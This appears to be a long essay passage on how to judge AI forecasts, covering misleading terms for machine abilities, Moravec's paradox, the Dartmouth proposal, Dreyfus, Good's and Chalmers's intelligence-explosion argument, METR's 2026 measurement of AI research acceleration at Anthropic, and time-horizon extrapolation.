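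SHRDLU, a program from 1971, had a vocabulary that included "red", "block" and "pick up". It could respond sensibly to a request to pick up a big red block, but only in its own small world, and the familiar words made it easy to forget this limit. Names of tests mislead in the same way. By 2021 machines had outscored people, typically hired online, on tests with titles such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objects that these tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and that machines could often score well through "shortcuts", statistical patterns in the data that correlated with the right answers.

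McDermott's trick of replacing a human word with a meaningless label also works on essays. If an argument stops being persuasive after the replacement, it depended on the human word. An IBM executive once boasted that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. With "G0034" in place of "read", the sentence still describes impressive speed, but nobody would take it as a reason to trust Watson's medical advice.

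Words that play down a machine's abilities need evidence as much as "UNDERSTAND" did. For example, an article from the University of Sydney (2026) says that in large language models language is the intelligence and "there's nothing underneath", which is a conclusion about how the models work.

Brooks (2017) described a related problem with "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's term for words that carry many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, learning the tune of a new song and learning your way around a city are very different. When people hear that a machine has learned something, they picture the way a person would learn it. The word may be accurate in one of its senses, which makes this mistake harder to spot than the one McDermott described. Brooks mostly blames press offices and headlines, which tend to shorten a careful researcher's "one kind of learning" to "learning". Readers can judge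 such a claim by asking which meaning of the word researchers have demonstrated.

Readers can infer too much from what a machine does. Brooks separates performance, which is doing a particular task, from competence, the wider ability we assume lies behind it. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we expect them to know how to pay for the bus. If a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we expect them to know the shape of a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer such questions. For any feat described in an essay, a reader can list what else a person who managed it could do, then check whether anyone has tested the machine on those things.

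The inference has become safer since then, because a present-day chatbot that captions the photograph can also talk about Frisbees and babies. But it is still unreliable, and can lead us to underestimate a machine as well as overestimate it. Brooks mentions a hardware-store employee who sends us to the garden tools when we ask for electrical fittings. We'd conclude that this person doesn't know the shop. Sceptics often conclude in the same way that a chatbot is generally incompetent because it made a silly mistake. But abilities that occur together in people can occur separately in machines, so we can infer less from one bad answer by a chatbot than from one by an employee.

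### Hard for whom?

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Seeing and moving draw on about a billion years of accumulated experience, built into large parts of the brain, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin layer on top. We are so good at the old skills that we don't notice how difficult they are.

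Able researchers have overlooked how hard it is for computers to do things that people find easy. Simon held that everything interesting in thought takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognise your mother, which leaves out most of seeing. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, suggested that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what goes on in that second. She also objects to DeepMind researchers calling the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, since it is challenging for people but charades would be much harder for a computer.

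When an essay calls a task hard, readers can ask whether it is hard for people or for machines, and how the author knows. The paradox also means that sceptics can't treat a robot's inability to help a patient out of bed as evidence that machines are far from solving open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, this didn't indicate that robot carers were close either.

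Moravec's paradox doesn't reliably predict which tasks will be hard for machines. In 2021, Mitchell's examples of things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines included carrying on a conversation. Within two years ChatGPT was doing that with millions of people. Moravec's explanation, that the skills that evolved earliest are the hardest to reproduce, might have suggested more caution about this example, since language is much younger than eyesight, but that is easy to see in hindsight.

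Mitchell's list also includes the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, which is still disputed. Forecasters who date AI by when computers will match the brain's capacity assume that the body contributes nothing essential. Mitchell cites evidence that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving, and that many abstract concepts have physical roots. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the reply that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. The Daily Nous writer finds this reply poor. Hawking is a weak example, because he grew up able-bodied and fell ill as a young man. The alien is a better one, but it shows only that we could recognise intelligence without seeing a body, not that anyone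 could build it without one. Mitchell's evidence is also limited, because it concerns how human intelligence works, and a machine might manage the same tasks in another way.

### What the Dartmouth group took for granted

The plan for the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College is good practice for this method because able, careful people wrote it and were still wrong. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) based the plan on the assumption that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Unlike most essayists, they called their assumption a conjecture.

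The four researchers had reasons to be confident. Claude Shannon had created the statistical theory of information. Marvin Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design the IBM 701 and had worked on getting machines to do jobs that only people had done before. John McCarthy had studied the mathematics of thought and of abstract computers. All of them were used to turning a messy problem into a simple model and getting results from it. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that this record was the real basis for the plan, and that the new problems looked to the group like ones it already knew how to solve.

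The proposal is also more modest than its reputation. It divides the work into seven topics, including language, networks of neurons, self-improvement and creativity. McCarthy and colleagues discussed the idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, but admitted that nobody had formulated it very precisely or worked out examples. They also suggested that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some well-guided randomness, and called this suggestion "clearly incomplete".

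The Dartmouth proposal moved from what was possible "in principle" to what ten people could do in one summer without stating the assumption that connected the two. A precise description of how people use language might exist without anybody being able to find it. Armstrong and colleagues place the error roughly at this step. The group understood concepts such as language informally and could capture a little of that understanding in a formal model, so they supposed they could capture the rest. Nobody had yet noticed Moravec's paradox, and people had only human intuition to judge which tasks were difficult.

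"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" also stated one assumption that turned out badly, that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but people's inability to write programs that made full use of it. Capacity mattered a great deal for neural networks, which the proposal listed as a problem needing more theoretical work. According to Mitchell, huge collections of data from the web and fast parallel chips, along with better training methods, finally allowed these networks to take off around 2010.

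The conjecture proved unnecessary, at least for language. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could still say that nobody had completed any of the tasks in the proposal. Machines now use language fluently without the kind of precise description that the Dartmouth group had planned to look for. Engineers train a language model on text, and they couldn't write out the rules it ends up following.

### Good criticism and bad forecasts

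Dreyfus was right about the state of AI in 1965, and often for the right reasons. He saw that the translation programs of the day could not handle ambiguity and context, and that decent computer chess was a long way off. But he also argued that people rely on three abilities that nobody could program: a background awareness of things they aren't attending to, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance of ambiguity. In his view, everyday language requires these abilities, and so does chess, because there are too many possible moves to check them all. He concluded that digital computers would be confined to simpler work, that "the boundary is near", and that truly intelligent machines could not be digital.

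Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's chess prediction in 1997, thirty years after its deadline. It was a digital computer, the kind of machine Dreyfus thought unsuitable, and today's language models also run on digital computers. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had already made fun of Dreyfus's exaggerated claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues advise judging him by what he wrote in 1965, which strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

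Hubert Dreyfus's argument also rests on an unstated assumption, that a digital computer can cope with ambiguity only if somebody has first broken the skill down into explicit steps. The Dartmouth group's central conjecture reflected a similar assumption, but the group expected people to find the steps, and Dreyfus expected them to fail. He was largely right, but this mattered much less once machines learned from examples. That approach already existed in early AI, which Dreyfus and his brother later described as two schools, one based on logic and the other on statistics and the brain. Dreyfus had predicted the first school's failure well, but that failure did not settle what the second could do.

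Brooks made a similar mistake in September 2017. He wrote that no existing program could understand a one-page program as well as a new student could after a month of their first programming class. This was a fair description of 2017, but he used it to show how far machines were from writing AI software better than people do. In October 2026 Infobae published *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, which reported on a securities filing in which Anthropic gave that figure for its own model's share of code contributions.

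The two claims are about different things. A share of code is a measure of output, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. The objection that Claude writes programs without understanding them relies on a word that Brooks lists as misleading when people apply it to machines, but the comparison with a student suggests a test for it. A teacher finds out whether a student understands a page of code by asking what it does, where the bug is and how to change it. A system that writes most of a large company's software has to work these things out constantly. By that test, the gap Brooks described closed within nine years.

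He had good reason to be less sure. In the same essay he wrote that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and that other neglected lines of research might also produce sudden jumps. One such jump was already under way, since "Attention Is All You Need", the paper behind today's language models, had appeared that June. If such jumps are unpredictable, neither critics nor enthusiasts can know how soon the next one will come.

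Critics get into this position because finding a hole in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Suppose a reader gives human-level AI by 2035 a one-in-five chance, then reads an essay that makes it seem much likelier, then discovers that the essay commits the first-step fallacy. The reader should go back to one in five, not down to zero. Getting any lower takes a separate argument, and the usual one has a gap of its own:

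1. Present methods can't do Y. (stated)
2. Nobody knows what would. (stated)
3. Nobody will find out soon, and present methods won't improve enough to make it unnecessary. (not stated)
4. Therefore Y is a long way off.

Line 3 is a forecast, and it needs as much support as the enthusiast's claim that more work of the same kind will be enough.

### Whether benchmark success carries over

Most recent essays start from test scores rather than chess victories, so experiments can examine Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. "Humanity's Last Exam", which presents a set of very hard academic questions, states that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers but "would not alone suggest" AGI, as the University of Sydney article reports. The article adds that developers tune their models for the leaderboards, and compares this to cramming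 for an exam.

In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, Mitchell accepted that AI systems had beaten people on many tests of humanlike abilities, but said they still struggled, in ways that people don't, with real tasks that called for those abilities. She blamed this partly on poor experiments. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of the talk, recommends borrowing methods from research on babies and animals. Psychologists in those fields can't rely on what their subjects say about themselves, so they have to design tests in which a subject with the real ability would behave differently from one using a trick. One of Mitchell's 2026 papers, written with Claas Beger and others, is about separating performance from competence in tests of abstract reasoning.

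Others think that better tests of the same sort would still measure the wrong thing. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as much broader than solving tasks. People also learn quickly from one another, work out how tasks fit together and act on the physical world. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a proposal in *Science* to stop asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a human. These objections matter a lot for an essay that draws conclusions about general intelligence, but less for one that predicts only which paid jobs machines will do, because an employer may not care whether the system has these other abilities.

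The best evidence on the other side comes from work that isn't a test. Leaked exam questions can't explain the Navier–Stokes result, because the problem was unsolved and there was no answer to memorise. But mathematics is the kind of work that Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect from machines early. Freelance projects are more varied, and the trend there favours those who think that test success carries over. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent failed at almost everything in October 2025, which fits the gap that Mitchell described that December, but by November 2026 the best score had passed 40 per cent. An essayist who quotes her keynote today to describe current systems is therefore using evidence from before most of that rise. The leading model still failed more than half of the projects, however, and anyone who treats a near-perfect exam score as proof of general ability has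 to explain why.

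## Assumptions behind the step from human-level AI to superintelligence

Essayists who argue at length that machines will reach human level often spend only a sentence or two claiming that the machines will then improve themselves and that superintelligence will follow. I. J. Good gave this idea its standard form in 1965. He described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

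Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each one would take to design. His premises would hold even if a machine took forty years to design a successor one per cent better than itself, but that would be too slow to call an explosion.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructed the argument to show exactly what an opponent has to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

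1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence. If machines try hard to design better machines and can't, the argument has failed, because inability doesn't count as a defeater. He admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a failure of the argument, which matters now that a shortage of computing power is a common objection.

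Chalmers's time frames are much looser than those of most essays. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, and he put the odds of it arriving before 2100 at a little over even. An essayist who cites him to support a prediction of superintelligence a year after AGI needs a separate argument for that timing.

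Chalmers's main argument that AI will arrive is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave as a person does. Some critics hold that the brain does things no ordinary computer can do. He answers that the argument doesn't require AI to run on an ordinary computer. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He argues that AI will lead to AI+ because people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving, unlike human reproduction.

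The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a machine 10 per cent better than its designers can make a successor only 5 per cent better than itself, which can then manage only a 2.5 per cent improvement, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

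Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Two years later, he replied to 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis (Chalmers 2012).

The argument also compares a machine with a single person, but thousands of people design a modern AI system, using enormous computing centres and the results of each other's failed experiments. A machine could therefore be more intelligent than any one of them and still be a worse designer than all of them together. An essayist can answer this objection by supposing that a company runs many copies of the machine, but then the conclusion depends on how much computing power is available.

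### How fast the improvements come

Good's argument depends on how much ability a given amount of extra research adds, a quantity that hardly any essay mentions. In a simple model, a system's ability, A, equals the total research effort ever put into it, raised to the power r. If the AI also does all the research itself, a system twice as able supplies effort twice as fast.

Doubling A requires multiplying the total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The AI also starts each doubling working twice as fast as it did at the start of the previous one. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The results below assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

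| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the one before | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 12, 11.3, 10.6, 9.9 | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 2.16 | 12, 13, 14, 15.1 | 14.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Over 1,000 years |

With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Ability would then be infinite, which is impossible, so some limit outside the model must take effect by that date. With r = 1, the doublings stay 12 months apart. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so self-improvement continues for ever but keeps slowing.

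Over any period a forecaster is likely to care about, r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 give rather similar results. People who discuss the intelligence explosion tend to treat r = 1 as the dividing line because there is eventually a runaway only above it. But showing that r is slightly above 1 doesn't establish that anything dramatic will happen soon, and a thousandfold gain within fifteen years may still be possible if r is slightly below 1.

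Some essays simply assume that the research never gets harder. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers. Once the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years and the next ones take one year, six months, three months and so on, so the series ends after four years. This requires each doubling to take as much thinking as the last, which is even more favourable than r = 2. Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion" and points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

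The model leaves out a great deal:

- **Computing power.** More able researchers still need machines on which to train and run AI, and chip factories take years to build.
- **Experiments.** Some results arrive only when a training run finishes. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their own much larger model to allow for the training needed before software improvements take effect, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.
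- **Crowding.** Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual economic models for assuming that enough researchers, all working at once, could make technology advance as fast as anyone liked.
- **Physical limits.** Finite energy is enough to rule out infinite speed. Chalmers accepts this, but doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit.

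It also treats r as fixed, but in a real research field r might be high while there are easy ideas to find and much lower later.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about growth. In Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Even a quantity that doubles every two years, which is fast by almost any standard, takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts growth like that in Bostrom's model should give correspondingly strong evidence that it will start and that it will last.

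Sustaining the acceleration is the harder part. He uses human population to warn that early acceleration, even when real, can be a poor guide to where growth ends. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model published in 1960, it reached infinity by 2026. It is now 2026, and demographers expect the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad expects AI progress to slow down mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between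 1971 and 2014, and computer chips kept improving on schedule only because the industry added far more people and money.

The chip figures contradict Yudkowsky's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but they also show that diminishing returns don't prevent a runaway by themselves. At one doubling every two years, 43 years is about 21 doublings, so an eighteen-fold rise in the effort per doubling comes to only about 14 per cent more effort each time. If the researchers had doubled their output whenever the chips doubled in power, they would have easily outpaced the rising difficulty. In the model above, this corresponds to an r of about 5. A runaway depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the supply of effort, and the drug figures look much worse for an optimist than the chip figures do.

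AI research may not resemble either. In September 2026, the writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam used data on AI itself to estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

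Thorstad also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest part. For example, a research project might need 90 days of thinking and programming and 10 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days. That is ten times faster, but further improvement in the AI's thinking makes no difference. For some experiments, a clever enough researcher could plausibly find ways to learn as much from shorter runs, but an essayist who relies on this to answer Thorstad is making another prediction and should say so.

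Thorstad argues against a strong claim, that growth will continue until machines exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. But machines far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work could arrive after a few doublings, without runaway growth and with r well below 1. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore refutes only the predictions of superintelligence that depend on it.

### One scale or many abilities

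Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Without that assumption, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning. A machine that proves theorems nobody else can prove but fails to edit a video surpasses that human in one ability and falls short in another.

Other authors are often vaguer. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, looking for their assumptions. They found many bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth. The papers defined AI in very different ways, some by comparing it with people at complicated games and others by whether it was conscious. The review covers papers found in September 2024 and leaves out the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place, so it doesn't assess the more careful models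 that forecasters have since published there.

One way to avoid the problem is to base the argument on a single ability instead of general intelligence. A self-improvement loop needs AI that is good at AI research, even if it is bad at other things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that today's models are narrow, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he says it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, and he expects AI that is disproportionately good at research to make an advance of that size in a single year.

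Patel's version replaces the assumption that intelligence is one quantity with the assumption that progress in AI research makes AI better at nearly everything. Decent evidence supports this second assumption. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

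A reader named Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped what she thinks is most of the work of making AGI. Before a machine can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures what people want. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer is strongest for abilities that a computer can easily test thousands of times a day. Nobody has a comparable test for helping a frail patient out of bed or for judging whether a ten-year plan was wise. Self-improving AI might therefore improve quickly in some fields and slowly in others, and an essay that predicts superintelligence from self-improving AI has to explain how the slow fields catch up.

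### When superintelligence becomes magic

In 2017 Rodney Brooks criticized a different weakness in these essays. He cited Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it glow, play music and display the pages of his *Principia*. He has no idea how it works, so he can't guess its limits. He might well suppose it could turn lead into gold, and he would be unlikely to guess that it needs recharging.

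Brooks thinks that when we imagine superintelligence, we are like Newton trying to guess the limits of an iPhone. We don't know how to build superintelligence, so an author can give it any power the story requires. When Brooks raised doubts, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He called this a faith-based argument because nothing could refute it.

Some authors answer every obstacle to superintelligence by saying that the machine will be intelligent enough to overcome it. If experiments take time, it will find a way to do without them, and if computing power is short, it will need less. Either claim might be true, but great intelligence alone is not a reason to believe it. An author can avoid this criticism by naming something the machine couldn't do, such as learning the result of a year-long drug trial in an afternoon without data from which to infer it.

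Brooks applied his complaint about appeals to magic too broadly. An author who doesn't know what a superintelligence would do can still have good evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because people can measure that. Sceptics can appeal to magic too. The claim that some bottleneck will turn up is as hard to refute as the claim that a superintelligence will find a way, unless the sceptic names the bottleneck and says when it should start to show.

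### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

Until recently almost all of this was theory. The most direct evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, an AI evaluation group, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

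METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers the uncertainty within only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable ways gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Overall, METR estimated that the rate had about doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

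Faster progress isn't necessarily evidence that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, a change in how companies train AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI, but that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

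The guess about AI's share matters most for Good's argument, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, explaining that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see where METR looked before reporting that it found no clear ones. Even the public evidence depends on unreleased models. With only the released models, he writes, one could still argue that a single model was a jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

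METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. The scores cover only well-specified tasks, and on many of Anthropic's benchmarks they are close to the maximum, which makes further progress hard to measure. So there is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on such tasks, but weaker evidence that AI is the main cause.

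### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used it to bring their forecasts forward. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, counting 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. The result depends heavily on the inputs. The same calculation with METR's 1.4 for all developers gives about 1.3, and with the top of the confidence interval it gives more than 2.4.

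The figure surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 a probability of under 4 per cent. They used two methods to estimate the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones. Simple extensions of recent trends mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they instead kept only the simulated futures in their existing model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date was February 2027. Adding the condition that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May made the dates later.

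Similar dates from several methods are less reassuring than they seem, because the methods share much of the same evidence, including self-reports from Anthropic's employees and models. When a model gives a result a probability of under 4 per cent and the result apparently happens, either the model or the measurement was wrong. Filtering the simulations to match the result assumes that the measurement was right and that the few simulations that remain are realistic in other ways too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong and say they could not reach strong conclusions.

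However, several of the simple trend extensions don't assume that automation will speed up progress any further, so someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can't dismiss a 2027 date for automated research on that ground alone. The explosion matters for the next stage, when the authors expect automated researchers to produce systems better than top experts at virtually everything.

How strong the loop is now depends partly on how much faster the researchers themselves are working. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the redacted parts, estimates that it must be much more than twice as fast:

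- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside growing compute, so doubling the overall pace takes algorithmic progress two to three times as fast.
- Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

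Anthropic's staff report that AI speeds them up about 12 times, which fits, but such reports have far exceeded measured values before. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite a METR study from February that found AI sped programmers up by 1.04 to 1.2 times, and an Anthropic survey from April in which staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. Exaggeration doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two groups had different tools and METR thought its figures were too low, since programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

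Cotra finds her estimate alarming because a tool that makes researchers ten times faster is extraordinary and still improving. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her figures can also support scepticism, since they imply that ten times as much thinking produces only twice as much progress, and that researchers will need ever larger speed-ups to keep the new pace. Both readings are fair, and their forecasts differ because nobody knows whether AI's help will grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

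Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects it to take longer. On 27 November he debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the update, in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil says their biggest disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed stock of data so efficiently that it makes about ten years of progress in six months. The loop would have to keep going through many orders of magnitude, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. He gives the singularity a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

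METR's report can't settle their disagreement. Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the year METR studied. It is impressive that progress sped up without that growth having to speed up, but this doesn't test what happens when computing power stays fixed and AI has to supply all of the improvement. A doubling of the pace in one year also doesn't show whether the pace will double again. But a sceptic who said in September that there was no sign of acceleration, as Naam did, has to revise that part of the case.

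Erdil's forecast isn't reassuring either, because it gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within about three years. Most people wouldn't accept a chance that high for any other risk of that size. Patel reports that the two men agreed civilisation needs a plan in either case. An essayist who quotes only "2040" makes Erdil sound much less worried than he is.

### Questions for an essay that treats the step as automatic

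The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that often arrive together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Evidence for one is not enough for the others. For the middle claim, a reader can ask:

- Does the author say how much harder each improvement will be than the last? If not, what would it have to be for the predicted date to come out right?
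- How many doublings does the conclusion need, and how many has anyone observed?
- Which parts of the research would still take just as long if thinking took no time at all?
- Does the forecast allow computing power to keep growing, and could it grow that much by the date given?
- Has the author measured the ability that appears in the conclusion, or a benchmark score that might stand in for it?
- What does the author think a superintelligence could not do?
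- If the author says the step won't happen, what exactly will stop it, and what would we expect to see by next year if that were true?

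## Testing a trend line or a detailed scenario

Authors who put a date on a threshold have usually done one of two things. Some extend a measured trend into the future, which is extrapolation. Others tell a story in which one event leads to the next until the machines arrive. The assumptions behind a trend sit in a few numbers, while those behind a story are spread over many pages, so the two need different tests. For a trend, a reader can ask:

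1. What do the numbers measure?
2. How far does the date move when the inputs change?
3. Does any level on the trend amount to the threshold?
4. Why should the trend continue?

Many current forecasts are based on the trend in METR's "time horizon". In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it has flaws but is the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

### What a time horizon measures

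METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

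METR's time-horizon scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Nor does it mean the agent has an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

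By "a thousand-hour task", METR means work like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR times people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" takes a freelancer or a new employee two hours, and may take somebody who already knows the code much less.

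### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a target is

t = d × log2(target ÷ present)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the present value. If the horizon is 3 hours at 80 per cent success in April 2026, and the target is one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the target is about 667 times the present value, or about 9.4 doublings away.

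| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 37 months, mid-2029 | 52 months, summer 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 44 months, end of 2029 | 60 months, spring 2031 |

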